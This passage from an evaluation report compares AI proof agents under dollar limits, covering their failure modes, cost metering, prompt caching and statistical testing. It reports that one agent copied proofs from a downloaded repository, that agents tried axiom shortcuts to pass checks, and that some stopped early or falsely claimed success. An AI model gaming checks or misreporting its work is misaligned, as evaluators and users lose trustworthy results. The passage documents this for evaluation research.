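The equal scores hide very different kinds of failure. Silva and colleagues recorded how each failed attempt ended, across both experiments:

| How the failed attempt ended | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the $5 limit | 88 | 0 |
| Reached the four-hour limit | 0 | 25 |
| Agent stopped and reported the work incomplete | 19 | 99 |
| Agent stopped and claimed success | 0 | 2 |
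| Total | 107 | 126 |

Sol usually ran out of money, after a median of only 18 minutes of reasoning, while Luna never did. In practice, Sol's input tokens cost about 18 times as much as Luna's, which is close to the ratio of their list prices. On levels with at least 16 lemmas to rebuild, a successful Luna attempt took a median of 224 turns and 48 minutes of thinking and cost $0.49, compared with 78 turns, 11 minutes and $1.94 for Sol.

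On 44 levels, at least one Sol attempt ran out of money. Luna solved 16 of these. Sol solved ten of the 16 in another attempt but never solved the other six. On these 44 levels, Luna worked for a median of 79 minutes and spent $0.73. At that rate, four hours would cost about $2.20, so Luna could hardly have reached the $5 limit that both agents had, and in practice only the time limit constrained it.

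At equal token prices, the result would probably have been different. Luna's list prices are exactly a twentieth of Sol's. At Sol's rates, Luna's median success on the levels with 16 or more lemmas would have cost $9.80, and more than half of those successes would have cost more than $5. Silva and colleagues conclude that under a dollar budget, token prices affect the ranking as much as the models do.

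The tie between Sol and Luna in the second experiment is useful to a buyer, because Luna matched Sol's result for $162 instead of $768. But it doesn't establish which model is better at proofs, because nobody knows how many of Sol's 88 attempts that reached the $5 limit would have succeeded with $10 or $20. Sonnet's last place doesn't establish that it is the worst at proofs either, since nearly all of its failures also used the full $5.

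### Agents that stop before the limit

Luna ended 101 of its 126 failed attempts itself, at a median cost of about $0.40, although its instructions were to keep working. Silva and colleagues read the agent's closing reasoning in each case. In 44 of them, Luna stopped in the middle of a plan without giving a reason, just after rerunning the checks. In 25 it considered the remaining work too hard or had run out of ideas, and in 17 it decided the task was impossible as stated.

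The original projects contain a proof of every lemma that SeVerus removed, so these tasks were possible. In 6 of the 17 cases, Luna solved the same level in another attempt. Sol called three levels impossible but solved all of them in other attempts.

Studies of ordinary programming tasks with time limits have found similar behaviour. In *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026), the agents themselves ended 65.6% of runs on the AutoLab benchmark, after using a median of 32% of the budget. In most of their final messages they claimed that the work was complete, and they mentioned the time in only 3.4%. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) reports that for six of the models it tested, the median failed step used between 24% and 37% of the time allowed. The paper rightly adds that such runs can't show whether a larger budget would help, because the agents rarely use up the one they have.

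Agents also make the opposite mistake and keep spending when they should stop. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) distinguishes *premature handoff*, in which an agent stops before it has investigated enough, from *over-persistence*, in which it keeps spending after the evidence shows that it needs outside help. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed finished attempts to five models and asked at each step how much more budget the task would need, or whether it was impossible. The models usually underestimated the budget needed. On attempts that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget was gone.

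Stopping early isn't always bad for a buyer. Lin and colleagues estimated that ending an attempt when the model declares it impossible would save 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed attempts and reduce the success rate by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. But stopping early makes a pass rate under a dollar limit harder to interpret. Raising the limit might help Sol a good deal, whereas Luna would mostly need a harness that makes it continue after it stops. *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* (Willison, 2026) describes a command that keeps Codex working until it judges the goal complete or uses up a token budget. Turning on `/goal` creates a new configuration, and it still relies on the agent's own judgement.

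### Faults that the researchers disclosed

Silva and colleagues describe several problems with their own experiments, and other evaluators could easily run into the same ones.

Sol had internet access in a preliminary campaign, and in 11 attempts on NRKernel and Anvil it downloaded the original repository and copied the proofs. The researchers discarded the whole campaign and reran Sol and Luna with a network that reached only the model provider. Most of the Sonnet attempts predate this restriction, but the logs show no network use. The models could still have recalled proofs from training, since the projects are public, but this doesn't seem to explain much of Sol's success. On the 200 solved levels with hidden lemmas, Sol's proofs restated only 11% of the missing lemmas, although the figure for Vest was 73%.

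The original task description also mentioned an unenforced 30-minute limit on thinking, and some agents stopped because of it. The researchers removed the instruction and reran every series of attempts in which Luna had ended a failed attempt itself, as well as every series in which such a stop could have changed Sol's result. This was a sensible fix, but it may have favoured Luna slightly. Rerunning only series that contain failures replaces an agent's unlucky results while keeping its lucky ones, and the criterion for rerunning Luna's series was broader than the one for Sol's.

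Sonnet 4.6 was an old model by November 2026. The researchers chose it because an earlier Verus system had used that model line and it was the latest version their provider offered. Anthropic was by then selling Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same prices as GPT-6 Sol, so equal dollars would also have meant roughly equal tokens with that model. Because the study used the older model, we can infer little from its results about Codex and Claude Code as harnesses, or about Anthropic's current models.

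The agents often tried shortcuts that Verus alone would have accepted. The full acceptance check flagged at least one shortcut in 13% of Sol's attempts and 24% of Luna's. Because the agents could run this check themselves, they usually went back and wrote real proofs. Sol succeeded in 67 of its 72 flagged attempts and Luna in 101 of its 138. Only three final submissions passed Verus but failed the full check. Money spent on a shortcut counts toward the agent's limit, so an agent that sees the rejection early has more left for a proof.

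### Running a comparison with a dollar limit

#### Metering what each agent spends

The limit should apply to spending calculated from the token counts that the provider returns with each response. Built-in limits are convenient but don't measure the same thing in every harness. Claude Code can stop a run at a dollar amount, but Anthropic warns that this option relies on the program's own estimate, which can differ from the bill, and that spending can exceed the limit. Codex has a limit that covers all the agents in a session, but *Rollout Token Budgets in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that it counts tokens rather than dollars.

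A fairer method is to send both agents' requests through one gateway that logs and prices every call. Rao and colleagues did this for their own agent, and the total matched the billed cost of $169.89. It included failed responses and calls made by a second, cheaper model that looked up lemmas. It excluded the cost of the 127 containers that ran Lean, so even careful metering may not capture everything a buyer pays.

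Some overshoot is hard to avoid, because nobody knows what a response will cost until it is complete. Anthropic's *Session budgets*, which covers dollar limits for agents on its platform, gives the example of a session with a 50-cent limit that ends at 53 cents. The excess can be as large as the cost of one response for every sub-agent running at the time. Rao and colleagues avoided overshoot by telling the agent to test one more proof and submit when the money left was less than 2.5 times the cost of the most expensive turn so far. No proof cost more than $2.97 of the $3 allowed. Either method works if the evaluator uses it for every configuration and grades only what the agent had written when it was stopped.

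#### Telling the agent its budget

The 30-minute instruction shows why an agent's instructions should state only the limits that the evaluator enforces. It is less clear how much an agent should be told about its spending during the attempt. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) reports that web-search agents did better when they could see their remaining budget, because they adapted their strategy to it. By contrast, an early version of Rao and colleagues' agent, which reasoned about its budget, quit after spending $1.00 to $1.40 of its $3, so they stopped telling it the amount.

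Their task may explain the difference. A proof can nearly always be made a little shorter, so an agent shortening one has no natural stopping point, whereas an agent trying to complete a proof can stop once it succeeds. Not telling an agent its budget also has a risk, since the agent may guess wrongly. Luna ended six of its failed attempts because it judged that time or tokens were running out, although it never came near spending $5.

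For proof tasks, it therefore seems best to state the true limits at the start and give regular updates from the meter. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) includes a simple format in which a message after each tenth of the budget gives the amount used, the total and the remainder. The evaluator has to supply these messages, because the countdown that Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes for some of its models doesn't work in Claude Code. That countdown also counts tokens rather than dollars, and the model can exceed it. A pilot with and without the updates would show whether they make either agent stop early.

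#### Logging why each attempt ended

The log should record at least whether the attempt succeeded, reached the dollar limit, reached the time limit, crashed, or ended because the agent stopped. If the agent stopped, the log should also record whether it claimed success. Anthropic's platform does part of this automatically by giving sessions that run out of money a different stop reason from those that end normally.

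As with a time limit, these counts show whether the limit could have affected the ranking. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) compares an agent called SPELL with Codex on command-line tasks. SPELL had a limit of $5 per task and Codex had none, but SPELL never spent more than $2.66, so its limit made no difference. Codex exceeded $5 on one or two of the 80 tasks at each effort setting, and counting those attempts as exactly $5 did not change which agent was cheaper. A similar check on pass rates would count any task that Codex solved only after spending $5 as a failure.

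#### Rerunning failures with a higher limit

If many attempts reached the limit, the evaluator should rerun them with a higher one. Rerunning Sol's 88 capped attempts in SeVerus with a $20 limit would cost at most $1,760, compared with about $990 for all of Sol's attempts in the two experiments. Rerunning a random quarter of them would cost at most $440 and would still show whether Sol needed a larger budget or a better approach.

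Sol's results on the 44 levels suggest that some of these attempts would succeed on a second try even at $5. To separate the effect of the larger budget from luck, the evaluator can rerun the same tasks at $5 and $20 and compare the results. The evaluator can also continue the original attempt. On Anthropic's platform, a session that reaches its limit pauses with its files intact and resumes when the evaluator raises the limit. A resumed attempt is not quite the same as one that had $20 from the start, because the agent may have rushed its last steps if it knew that $5 was the limit.

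An evaluator with enough money can avoid the reruns by setting a high limit at the start and recording how much each agent had spent when it solved each task. Arnal and colleagues did this with their $200 limit, and they note that later evaluators can choose a smaller budget and still compare their results with the published curves. Those curves use prices from the time of the evaluation, so later evaluators should first recalculate the curves from the token counts.

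## Comparing what the proofs cost

A pass rate under a per-task dollar limit measures the share of tasks an agent can solve within that limit, but not how much it spent. Evaluators summarise spending in several ways, and the choice can change which of two agents looks cheaper.

### Four measures of cost

In an invented example, two agents attempt the same five tasks with a limit of $5 each. Agent A gives up at $3 if it hasn't found a proof. Agent B keeps going until it succeeds or runs out of money.

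| Task (invented) | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | solved, $1 | solved, $2 |
| 2 | solved, $3 | solved, $4 |
| 3 | gave up, $3 | solved, $4 |
| 4 | gave up, $3 | solved, $5 |
| 5 | gave up, $3 | failed, $5 |

Let C be an agent's total spending, N the number of attempts and S the number of tasks it solved.

| Measure | Formula | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost per attempt | C ÷ N | $2.60 | $4.00 |
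| Cost per solved task | C ÷ S | $6.50 | $5.00 |
| Cost at matched success | spending on the tasks that both solved | $4 | $6 |
| Tasks solved with a $3 cap | number solved for $3 or less | 2 | 1 |
| Tasks solved with a $5 cap | number solved for $5 or less | 2 | 4 |

A team can use the mean cost per attempt to budget for a batch of tasks. A's mean is lower, partly because A quits early. The cost per solved task is a better measure of what each finished proof costs, because the team also pays for failed attempts and can't know in advance which those will be. B is cheaper by this measure, but the result depends heavily on the limit. If the limit were $20 and B still failed task 5, B would have spent $35 on four proofs, or $8.75 each, and A would be cheaper by this measure too.

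*Cost at matched success* compares spending on tasks 1 and 2 only, and shows which agent produces the same proofs for less money. A curve of the number of tasks solved under each cap helps a buyer who hasn't chosen a cap yet. In this example, A solves more tasks with a $3 cap, and B solves more with a cap of $4 or higher.

*LEVER* (Jain, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant of the mean cost that charges every unsolved task at the full limit, $3 in its experiment. An agent then can't lower its mean by giving up early. In the example, this would raise A's mean from $2.60 to $3.80. It made little difference to *LEVER*'s results, because the rival agent had already spent the full $3 on 94% of the tasks it failed. For an agent that usually stops after 40 cents, as GPT-6 Luna did in SeVerus, most of the charge would be money it never spent.

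### How an agent's bill adds up

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so at each step the harness resends the whole transcript, including the instructions, the files the model has read, its earlier proof attempts and Lean's error messages. Providers make this affordable through *prompt caching*. They store text they have already processed and charge less when a later call begins with the same text.

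A bill has at least three parts: new input, cached input, and output, which includes reasoning tokens. Some providers also charge for writing text to the cache, and *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) notes that this price can depend on how long the cache lasts. In July 2026, OpenAI charged $2.50 per million tokens of new input for GPT-5.6-Terra, $0.25 for cached input, $3.125 for cache writes and $15 for output.

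Cached input is cheap per token, but the number of cached tokens grows with the square of the number of steps. If every step adds d tokens to the transcript, an agent reads about d × n(n − 1) ÷ 2 cached tokens over n steps. With 1,000 new tokens per step, 100 steps require about 5 million cached tokens and 200 steps about 20 million. At Terra's prices, going from 100 to 200 steps raises the cost of cached input from $1.24 to $4.98, while the cost of new input rises from $0.25 to $0.50.

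Measurements of real agents fit this pattern. In *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026), cached input made up 94.75% of all tokens in a set of software-engineering sessions, and output only 0.36%. Cached input per turn grew about fivefold over a session. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) measures spending rather than tokens. The share spent on cached input rises with context length, to 53% in one collection of recorded runs and 73% in another. With a context of 100,000 tokens, even a simple text search can cost as much as 10,000 tokens of new input.

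Deleting old material from an agent's context can raise the bill. The cache covers only the text before the first change, so the provider has to process everything after an edit again at full price. The agent may also need what the harness removed. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool output raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent spent extra turns working out what was missing and reading it again. Adding material can also raise the bill. In *Context Has a Price* (2026), a package of evidence about the code cut an agent's read and search commands by 6% in one test but raised the cost by 27%, assuming that cached input costs a tenth of new input.

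#### Codex on one string-splitting task

Yao and colleagues itemised the cost of one CLEVER task. The program returns the numbers from 0 to n as text, separated by spaces, and the specification requires that splitting the text at the spaces gives back the numbers. The proof is harder than it sounds because Lean's library has a theorem that splitting undoes joining for lists but no such theorem for strings, and Lean's function for splitting strings works byte by byte.

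Codex with GPT-5.6-Terra completed the proof for $8.67. Yao and colleagues' own system, CoCo-Prover, used the same model and cost $2.36. CoCo-Prover gives each model call only the material for the current goals.

| | Codex: tokens | Codex: cost | CoCo-Prover: tokens | CoCo-Prover: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 0.41 million | $1.02 | 0.43 million | $1.06 |
| Cached input | 26.68 million | $6.67 | 2.12 million | $0.53 |
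| Output | 0.07 million | $0.98 | 0.05 million | $0.77 |
| Total | 27.15 million | $8.67 | 2.59 million | $2.36 |

The two systems found similar proofs, of 149 and 191 lines, and their new input and output cost almost the same. Nearly all of the difference in cost came from cached input, which made up 77% of Codex's bill. Codex worked in one continuous conversation of about 193 steps and sent roughly 140,000 tokens at each step, totaling 27.08 million input tokens. CoCo-Prover made 161 calls, averaging 15,800 tokens each. Codex finished sooner, in 43 minutes compared with CoCo-Prover's 47.

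How much more expensive Codex looks therefore depends on the discount for cached input. The same token counts give these totals:

| Price of cached input | Codex | CoCo-Prover | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as new input | $68.69 | $7.12 | 9.6 |
| One tenth of new input (the actual price) | $8.67 | $2.36 | 3.7 |
| Free | $2.00 | $1.83 | 1.1 |

Counting only tokens gives a result close to the first row. It makes Codex look about ten times as expensive, although the buyer pays less than four times as much. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) sensibly uses the actual bill as its main measure, and adds the cost without the cache discount and a cost based on token counts where they help.

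### Should costs assume the same cache rate?

The share of input that comes from the cache can depend on a single software setting. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* when they compared their agent, AoA, with one from Amazon. Both write proofs for Isabelle, another proof assistant. Amazon's agent edits a text file and makes separate calls to check which goals remain. AoA edits a tree of proof steps, and every edit returns the new goals, so it needs far fewer calls.

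Amazon's agent turns on caching only when it runs on Amazon's own cloud platform. Xu and colleagues used Anthropic's service, so at first the agent paid full price for all its input. For the second benchmark, a part of NTP4VC called NTP4VC-Pearl, they changed its code to request caching. In both cases they also recalculated its costs as if it had achieved the same cache rate as AoA. These are the average costs per task, on tasks that both agents solved:

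| Model and benchmark | AoA | Amazon's agent, as run | Amazon's agent, at AoA's cache rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, miniF2F | $1.0 | $17.5 | $4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, NTP4VC-Pearl | $3.6 | $32.0 | $8.1 |
| GPT-5.5, NTP4VC-Pearl | $2.2 | $12.7 | $6.6 |

On miniF2F, the recalculation shrinks AoA's advantage from nearly 18-fold to less than fivefold. It seems right there, because a missing setting that a user could fix is not evidence about whether it is better to edit trees or text. It is also easier to trust because it works against the researchers' own system.

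The recalculated cost is harder to justify as an estimate of what Amazon's agent would cost in practice. After the code change, only 29% of the agent's input to Opus came from the cache, compared with about 94% for AoA. Nobody has shown that Amazon's agent could reach 94% without a deeper redesign. If the way an agent works prevents caching, its users pay more, and a recalculated cost leaves out that extra expense.

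Equalising can also favour the researchers' system, as it did in the LEVER comparison. LEVER splits a proof into subgoals and works on each in a separate, shorter conversation. Its rival, an agent from the company NearAI, keeps everything in one long conversation. On average, 93.7% of NearAI's input in a call came from the cache, compared with 86.2% for LEVER. Jain and colleagues calculated all costs as if 90% of input had come from the cache, a rate they had fixed before the evaluation. They used one rate because they wanted to compare the search methods, not the caching, and because the calls went through several providers.

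A few percentage points in the cache rate matter a great deal because new input cost 31 times as much as cached input at the prices used. If each agent's average cache rate applied to all its input, moving to a common rate of 90% would raise NearAI's input price by about 39% and lower LEVER's by 22%. LEVER's saving was 34% at the common rate but 16% at the agents' actual costs. Recalculating the costs also changed the pass rates, since a problem counted as solved only if its recalculated cost was at most $3. NearAI's pass rate was 80.0% with recalculated costs and 86.3% with actual costs.

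Jain and colleagues disclose both sets of results, but the abstract gives only the 34%. Long conversations get high cache rates because the agent keeps rereading earlier messages. The saving from caching partly offsets the cost of the conversation's length, so removing the saving while keeping that cost is unfair to NearAI. For a buyer, the actual cost is the better main result. The recalculated cost helps explain where a difference comes from, and it is most convincing when the cache rate reflects the provider or a faulty setting rather than the agent's design.

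It's better still to find caching problems before the comparison. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran several harnesses with the same open-weight model on a machine-learning task. At list prices, a run cost $0.08 through the pi harness and $1.86 through Claude Code, mostly because the provider served much less of Claude Code's input from its cache. They also cite a test of twelve harness configurations behind a single gateway, in which Claude Code received almost no cached input while the others received 56% to 85%. A gateway that an evaluator installs to meter both agents fairly can therefore make one of them far more expensive. A pilot should compare each agent's cache rate through the gateway with its rate on a direct connection to the provider.

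### CoCo-Prover and the official coding agents

Yao and colleagues give the most detailed cost comparison between a specialised prover and general-purpose coding agents in program verification. Their October 2026 paper tests CoCo-Prover on five Lean benchmarks with three models and compares it with each model's official coding agent: Codex for GPT-5.6-Terra, Gemini CLI for Gemini-3.5-Flash and DeepSeek Harness for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

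CoCo-Prover keeps a graph of the goals that are still open and the lemmas they depend on. At each step, a model acting as a router picks a group of related goals and decides how to work on them. It has four options:

- run Lean's automatic tactics, which needs no model call;
- have a model write a proof, with a chosen effort setting and number of corrections;
- propose an auxiliary lemma that several goals can share;
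- review a stuck proof and, if necessary, go back to an earlier point.

The router's initial rule is to prefer the cheapest option that leaves the theorems just as likely to be proved. CoCo-Prover tests proposed lemmas on concrete values before spending money to prove them. Once Lean accepts a lemma, later calls can use it without seeing how it was proved.

All the tasks were proof-only. Every system had up to $30 and five hours for each problem, or $60 and eight hours for each Vero repository. The systems used the same providers and had access to the same lemma search tool. CoCo-Prover was not given the dollar cap. The appendix includes CoCo-Prover's prompts but not the coding agents' instructions, so readers can't tell whether Codex was told its limits or instructed to keep trying.

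These are the results with GPT-5.6-Terra. The last two columns cover only the tasks that both systems solved.

| Benchmark (tasks) | Codex solved | CoCo-Prover solved | Solved by both | Codex's cost | CoCo-Prover's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVER (161) | 91.9% | 100% | 148 | $90.4 | $72.5 |
| VERINA (189) | 87.3% | 100% | 165 | $127.4 | $111.8 |
| AlgoVeri (77) | 67.5% | 89.6% | 52 | $35.3 | $32.0 |
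| NTP4VC (first 300) | 85.3% | 89.3% | 247 | $186.5 | $162.2 |
| Vero (43) | 2.3% | 53.5% | 1 | $1.6 | $3.6 |

(Yao and colleagues presumably used a repaired version of CLEVER, because the earlier audit had found entries that no program could satisfy.)

On the first four benchmarks, CoCo-Prover solved more tasks and spent 9% to 20% less on the shared ones. These savings are modest, and the smaller ones barely exceed the roughly 9% by which CoCo-Prover's total cost varied between repeated runs with Gemini. They may also depend on a few expensive tasks. If the string-splitting proof in the case study comes from the same runs, it accounts for more than a third of the $17.9 gap on CLEVER. The median per-task cost ratio would show whether CoCo-Prover is usually cheaper or just avoids very high costs on a few tasks.

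The savings were mostly larger with the other two models, ranging on the same four benchmarks from 15.5% to 43.5% against Gemini CLI and from 39.6% to 69.8% against DeepSeek Harness. The paper's headline figure of "up to 30.9%" comes from a comparison with a different system, Humanize, on CLEVER with GPT-5.6-Terra. With the same model, the saving over Humanize on AlgoVeri was 1.3%.

#### Codex's curve beyond $5

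Yao and colleagues also plotted the number of tasks solved against the cap, from $0 to $30 per problem, for the 427 tasks in CLEVER, VERINA and AlgoVeri. At $30, Codex had solved 365 tasks and CoCo-Prover 419. Codex solved relatively few additional tasks when the cap rose above about $5.

A comparison of these systems with a $5 limit would therefore have given Codex nearly the same score at a much lower maximum cost. Yao and colleagues say the curve flattened because extra money bought more of the same discarded work. That fits the failures they describe, but the curve would also be flat if Codex, like Luna in SeVerus, usually stopped on its own well below the cap. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing how much each of Codex's 62 failed attempts cost and why it ended.

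### What matched costs leave out

Yao and colleagues leave failed attempts out of their cost comparison because an agent deserves no credit for failing cheaply. Attempts that fail because they take a shortcut, such as adding an axiom, are especially cheap, and the team saw these shortcuts most often in the coding agents.

Because the measure leaves out failures, it covers only tasks the weaker system can solve. On VERINA, CoCo-Prover spent $111.8 on the 165 tasks that Codex also solved (about 68 cents each) and $133.6 on the 24 that Codex failed (about $5.57 each). The measure therefore excludes more than half of CoCo-Prover's spending, which is the part a buyer with hard tasks would care about most.

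The published tables also don't show which system is cheaper per solved task. CoCo-Prover solved every VERINA task for $245.4, or $1.30 per task. Codex spent $127.4 on its 165 successes, but the paper doesn't report what its 24 failures cost. Codex was cheaper per solved task only if those failures averaged less than about $3.60 each, and the $30 cap allows an average above or below that.

The matched set can also become too small for a meaningful comparison. On Vero with GPT-5.6-Terra, it contains one repository, where Codex spent $1.6 and CoCo-Prover spent $3.6. Yao and colleagues rightly put little weight on this result because the repository has only a few easy obligations. With Gemini-3.5-Flash, the set has three repositories and CoCo-Prover spent less, $24.6 compared with $55.0 for Gemini CLI. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the set is empty. The pass rates are more informative here, although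 Codex's single solve is hard to reconcile with the 25 solves that Ye and colleagues recorded for Codex with GPT-5.5.

Matched costs from different pairs can't be combined into a ranking either, because each pair has its own set of tasks. On CLEVER, CoCo-Prover's cost is $63.0 in the comparison with Ax-Prover-Base and $94.4 in the comparison with Humanize. Ranking three or more agents would require using only the tasks that all of them solved, which is an even smaller set.

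A subtler problem is that the matched comparison understates the cost of proofs from unreliable agents when each agent has one attempt per task. Suppose an agent spends $2 on every attempt at a certain theorem and succeeds half the time. Someone who keeps trying until it succeeds will pay $4 on average for the proof, but the comparison includes the task only when the single attempt succeeds, so it always records $2.

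An evaluator should therefore publish the matched cost along with the size of the matched set, the total spent on failures, and the curve of tasks solved against the budget cap. These all come from the same list of attempts, so reporting them takes little extra work.

### Subscriptions and changing prices

Many people use Codex or Claude Code through a monthly subscription, where an extra proof costs nothing until they reach a usage limit. Xu and colleagues bought $600 of Claude Code membership to run AoA, while Amazon's agent could only use the metered service and had a total budget of $3,000. They calculated all reported costs from token counts at standard prices. Using the amounts they actually paid would have made AoA look cheaper because of Anthropic's discount to subscribers.

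This makes the comparison fair, but the results don't predict a subscriber's bill. Subscribers would find it more useful to know how many tasks an agent solves before it uses up a month's allowance. Vendors can change those allowances, so such a result needs a date and the name of the plan.

Metered prices can depend on the time of day. In the CoCo-Prover paper, Yao and colleagues priced DeepSeek-V4-Flash at $0.44 per million tokens of new input, $0.014 for cached input and $1.32 for output. These were the peak-hour rates in August 2026, and off-peak rates were half as high. The LEVER paper, from an overlapping team, uses exactly half of each price. At CoCo-Prover's prices, LEVER's average of $0.95 per problem would be $1.90, and its $3 cap would be $6.

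Price changes alter the cost ratio between two agents that use the same model only if the prices of new input, cached input and output change by different factors. At the DeepSeek prices that Yao and colleagues used, with the same token counts, Codex would cost 2.2 times as much as CoCo-Prover on the string-splitting task rather than 3.7 times, because DeepSeek's discount for cached input is larger.

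### Records that let others recompute the cost

A reader can recompute the results at new prices only if the evaluator publishes enough detail:

- For every model call, the log needs separate counts of new input, cached input, cache writes and output. In the sessions described in *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, the service's field for input tokens covered only uncached input. Adding it to the output would have missed more than 99% of the tokens.
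- The token counts need the model's name and a dated price list beside them. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) fixes its prices in the paper and releases the records of its runs, which makes every cost figure reproducible.
- Costs should be available for every attempt, including failures. Rao and colleagues list the spending on each of their 60 proofs separately for the two models that their agent used.
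- The evaluator has to say how it treats text that all attempts share, such as the harness's instructions. The first attempt pays to process this text and later ones may find it in the cache, so the order of the runs can affect their cost. *Context Has a Price* counts only the cache hits that a run could have produced by itself, while *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* charges every run the cached price for the shared text. Either rule removes the advantage of going later.

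The totals should also match the provider's bill. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Code reported 3.5 times the true cost because it applied its own price table to another provider's models. The gateway in the same experiments recorded total input and output correctly but dropped the details of reasoning tokens and recalculated the cache counts, so an evaluator can't assume a gateway's log is complete.

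Like Rao and colleagues, Yao and colleagues don't count the cost of running Lean, so CoCo-Prover's automatic tactics are treated as free even though they use processor time. Yao and colleagues also leave out the cost of searching for lemmas, which ran on a separate server with a graphics processor. These omissions probably matter little when a proof costs several dollars in tokens, but they could matter more with a cheap model. An evaluator can report processor hours alongside the token cost.

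## How many runs a comparison needs

Most of the pass rates and costs in the previous sections come from one attempt at each task. Repeating the experiments would change these numbers, because an agent that proves a theorem on one attempt may fail on the next. Choosing different tasks would also change them. An evaluator therefore needs to know how large a difference chance alone could produce, and how many tasks and attempts it takes to detect a real difference.

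### Two sources of chance

Suppose an agent has a probability p of solving a particular task in one attempt. On easy tasks p is close to 1, on hopeless ones it is close to 0, and on borderline tasks it is somewhere in between. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the uncertainty of a score into two parts. For a pass rate over n tasks with k attempts at each, the variance is

V ÷ n + W ÷ (nk)

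V is the variance of p across tasks, and W is the average of p(1 − p), which measures how much the agent's results vary between runs of the same task. The square root of the whole expression is the *standard error*. A measured pass rate usually falls within two standard errors of the true one.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes data noise, which comes from the choice of tasks, from prediction noise, which comes from variation between runs on the same task. A team that wants to verify one particular set of programs only needs to account for prediction noise. A claim that an agent is better at this kind of task in general must account for both, because the chosen tasks might happen to suit that agent. The paper points out that most evaluations are meant to support the broader claim.

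Suppose a hypothetical agent attempts 43 tasks, the same number as in Vero. It always solves 14, never solves another 14, and has an even chance of solving each of the remaining 15. Its true pass rate is 50%, V is 0.163 and W is 0.087.

| Attempts per task | Standard error, these tasks | Standard error, tasks of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 points | 7.6 points |
| 5 | 2.0 points | 6.5 points |
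| 20 | 1.0 point | 6.2 points |

Repeated attempts soon show how well the agent does on these 43 tasks, but they reveal little about how well it would do on similar tasks in general. Even unlimited attempts would leave a standard error of about 6 points on that broader estimate.

### What one run of 43 tasks can show

In Vero's proof-only mode, Codex at xhigh effort completed 25 of the 43 repositories and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 10. A good way to put an interval around such a rate is the *Wilson interval*, which behaves better than the usual "plus or minus two standard errors" when there are few tasks or the rate is close to 0% or 100%. For an observed rate r over n tasks, its ends are

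(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. This gives 43% to 72% for Codex and 13% to 38% for Opus.

With one attempt per task, these intervals already include both sources of chance, because V + W then equals r(1 − r). But they assume that the tasks are a random sample of a larger population. Ye and colleagues instead chose their repositories for diversity, a range of difficulty and ease of translation into Lean, so "repositories of this kind" is a loose description of what the intervals cover.

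The reliability of a claim about these 43 repositories alone depends on how much an agent's score changes from run to run. If the invented agent were run twice, its two scores would differ by at least three tasks 36% of the time and by at least five tasks 10% of the time. A five-task gap is almost 12 percentage points, which would look like a clear win on most leaderboards.

### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

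When both agents attempted the same tasks, comparing them task by task uses more of the information than computing a separate interval for each. The same tasks tend to be hard for both agents, so much of the luck in the choice of tasks affects both scores and cancels out in the comparison. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two models with pass rates around 50% must differ by 11 points to reach significance if the analyst treats their scores as unrelated. A task-by-task comparison lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many attempts lowers it to between 2 and 4.

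When each agent attempts each task once, the standard method is the *exact McNemar test*, which uses only the discordant tasks, those that one agent solves and the other fails. If both agents have the same chance of solving any given task, each discordant task is equally likely to favor either agent. Suppose agent A solves six tasks that B fails, and B solves none that A fails. Under that assumption, the chance of a result this one-sided in either direction is 2 × (½)⁶, or about 0.03. With five such tasks it is about 0.06, so a comparison with fewer than six discordant tasks can't reach the conventional threshold of 0.05.

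In Vero's code-and-proof mode, Codex at xhigh effort solved 20 repositories that Opus did not, and Opus solved one that Codex did not. The test gives p of about 0.00002, so Codex's lead is very unlikely to be luck. Opus's lead over Codex at medium effort is less certain. Opus completed eight repositories and Codex at medium effort completed two. If both of those two were among Opus's eight, the tasks only one of them completed split 6 to 0 and p is 0.03. If neither was, they split 8 to 2 and p is 0.11. Readers can't work out the overlap from the totals alone, which is a good reason to publish the result for every task.

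Comparing several configurations also raises the chance of a false positive. Four configurations make six pairs, and if the pairs were independent and all the agents equally good, at least one pair would look significant at the 0.05 level about 26% of the time. To reduce this risk, the evaluator can name the main comparison in advance or require a smaller p-value for each pair.

#### Tasks needed to detect a difference

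The *power* of a comparison is its chance of detecting a real difference. The table gives the approximate number of tasks needed for 80% power at the 0.05 threshold, with one attempt per task.

| Share of tasks that are discordant | 5-point difference | 10-point difference | 20-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 630 | 155 | 37 |
| 30% | 940 | 230 | 56 |
| 40% | 1,250 | 310 | 76 |

Suppose exactly one of the two agents solves the task in 30% of cases, and their solve rates differ by 10 points. Then one agent wins on 20% of the tasks and the other on 10%, and it takes about 230 tasks to tell this from an even split. Most sets of verification tasks are smaller. AutoSpec has 159 programs, VERINA has 189, and CLEVER has 78 entries with a sound specification. With 43 tasks and the same 30%, the difference would have to be about 23 points to be detected.

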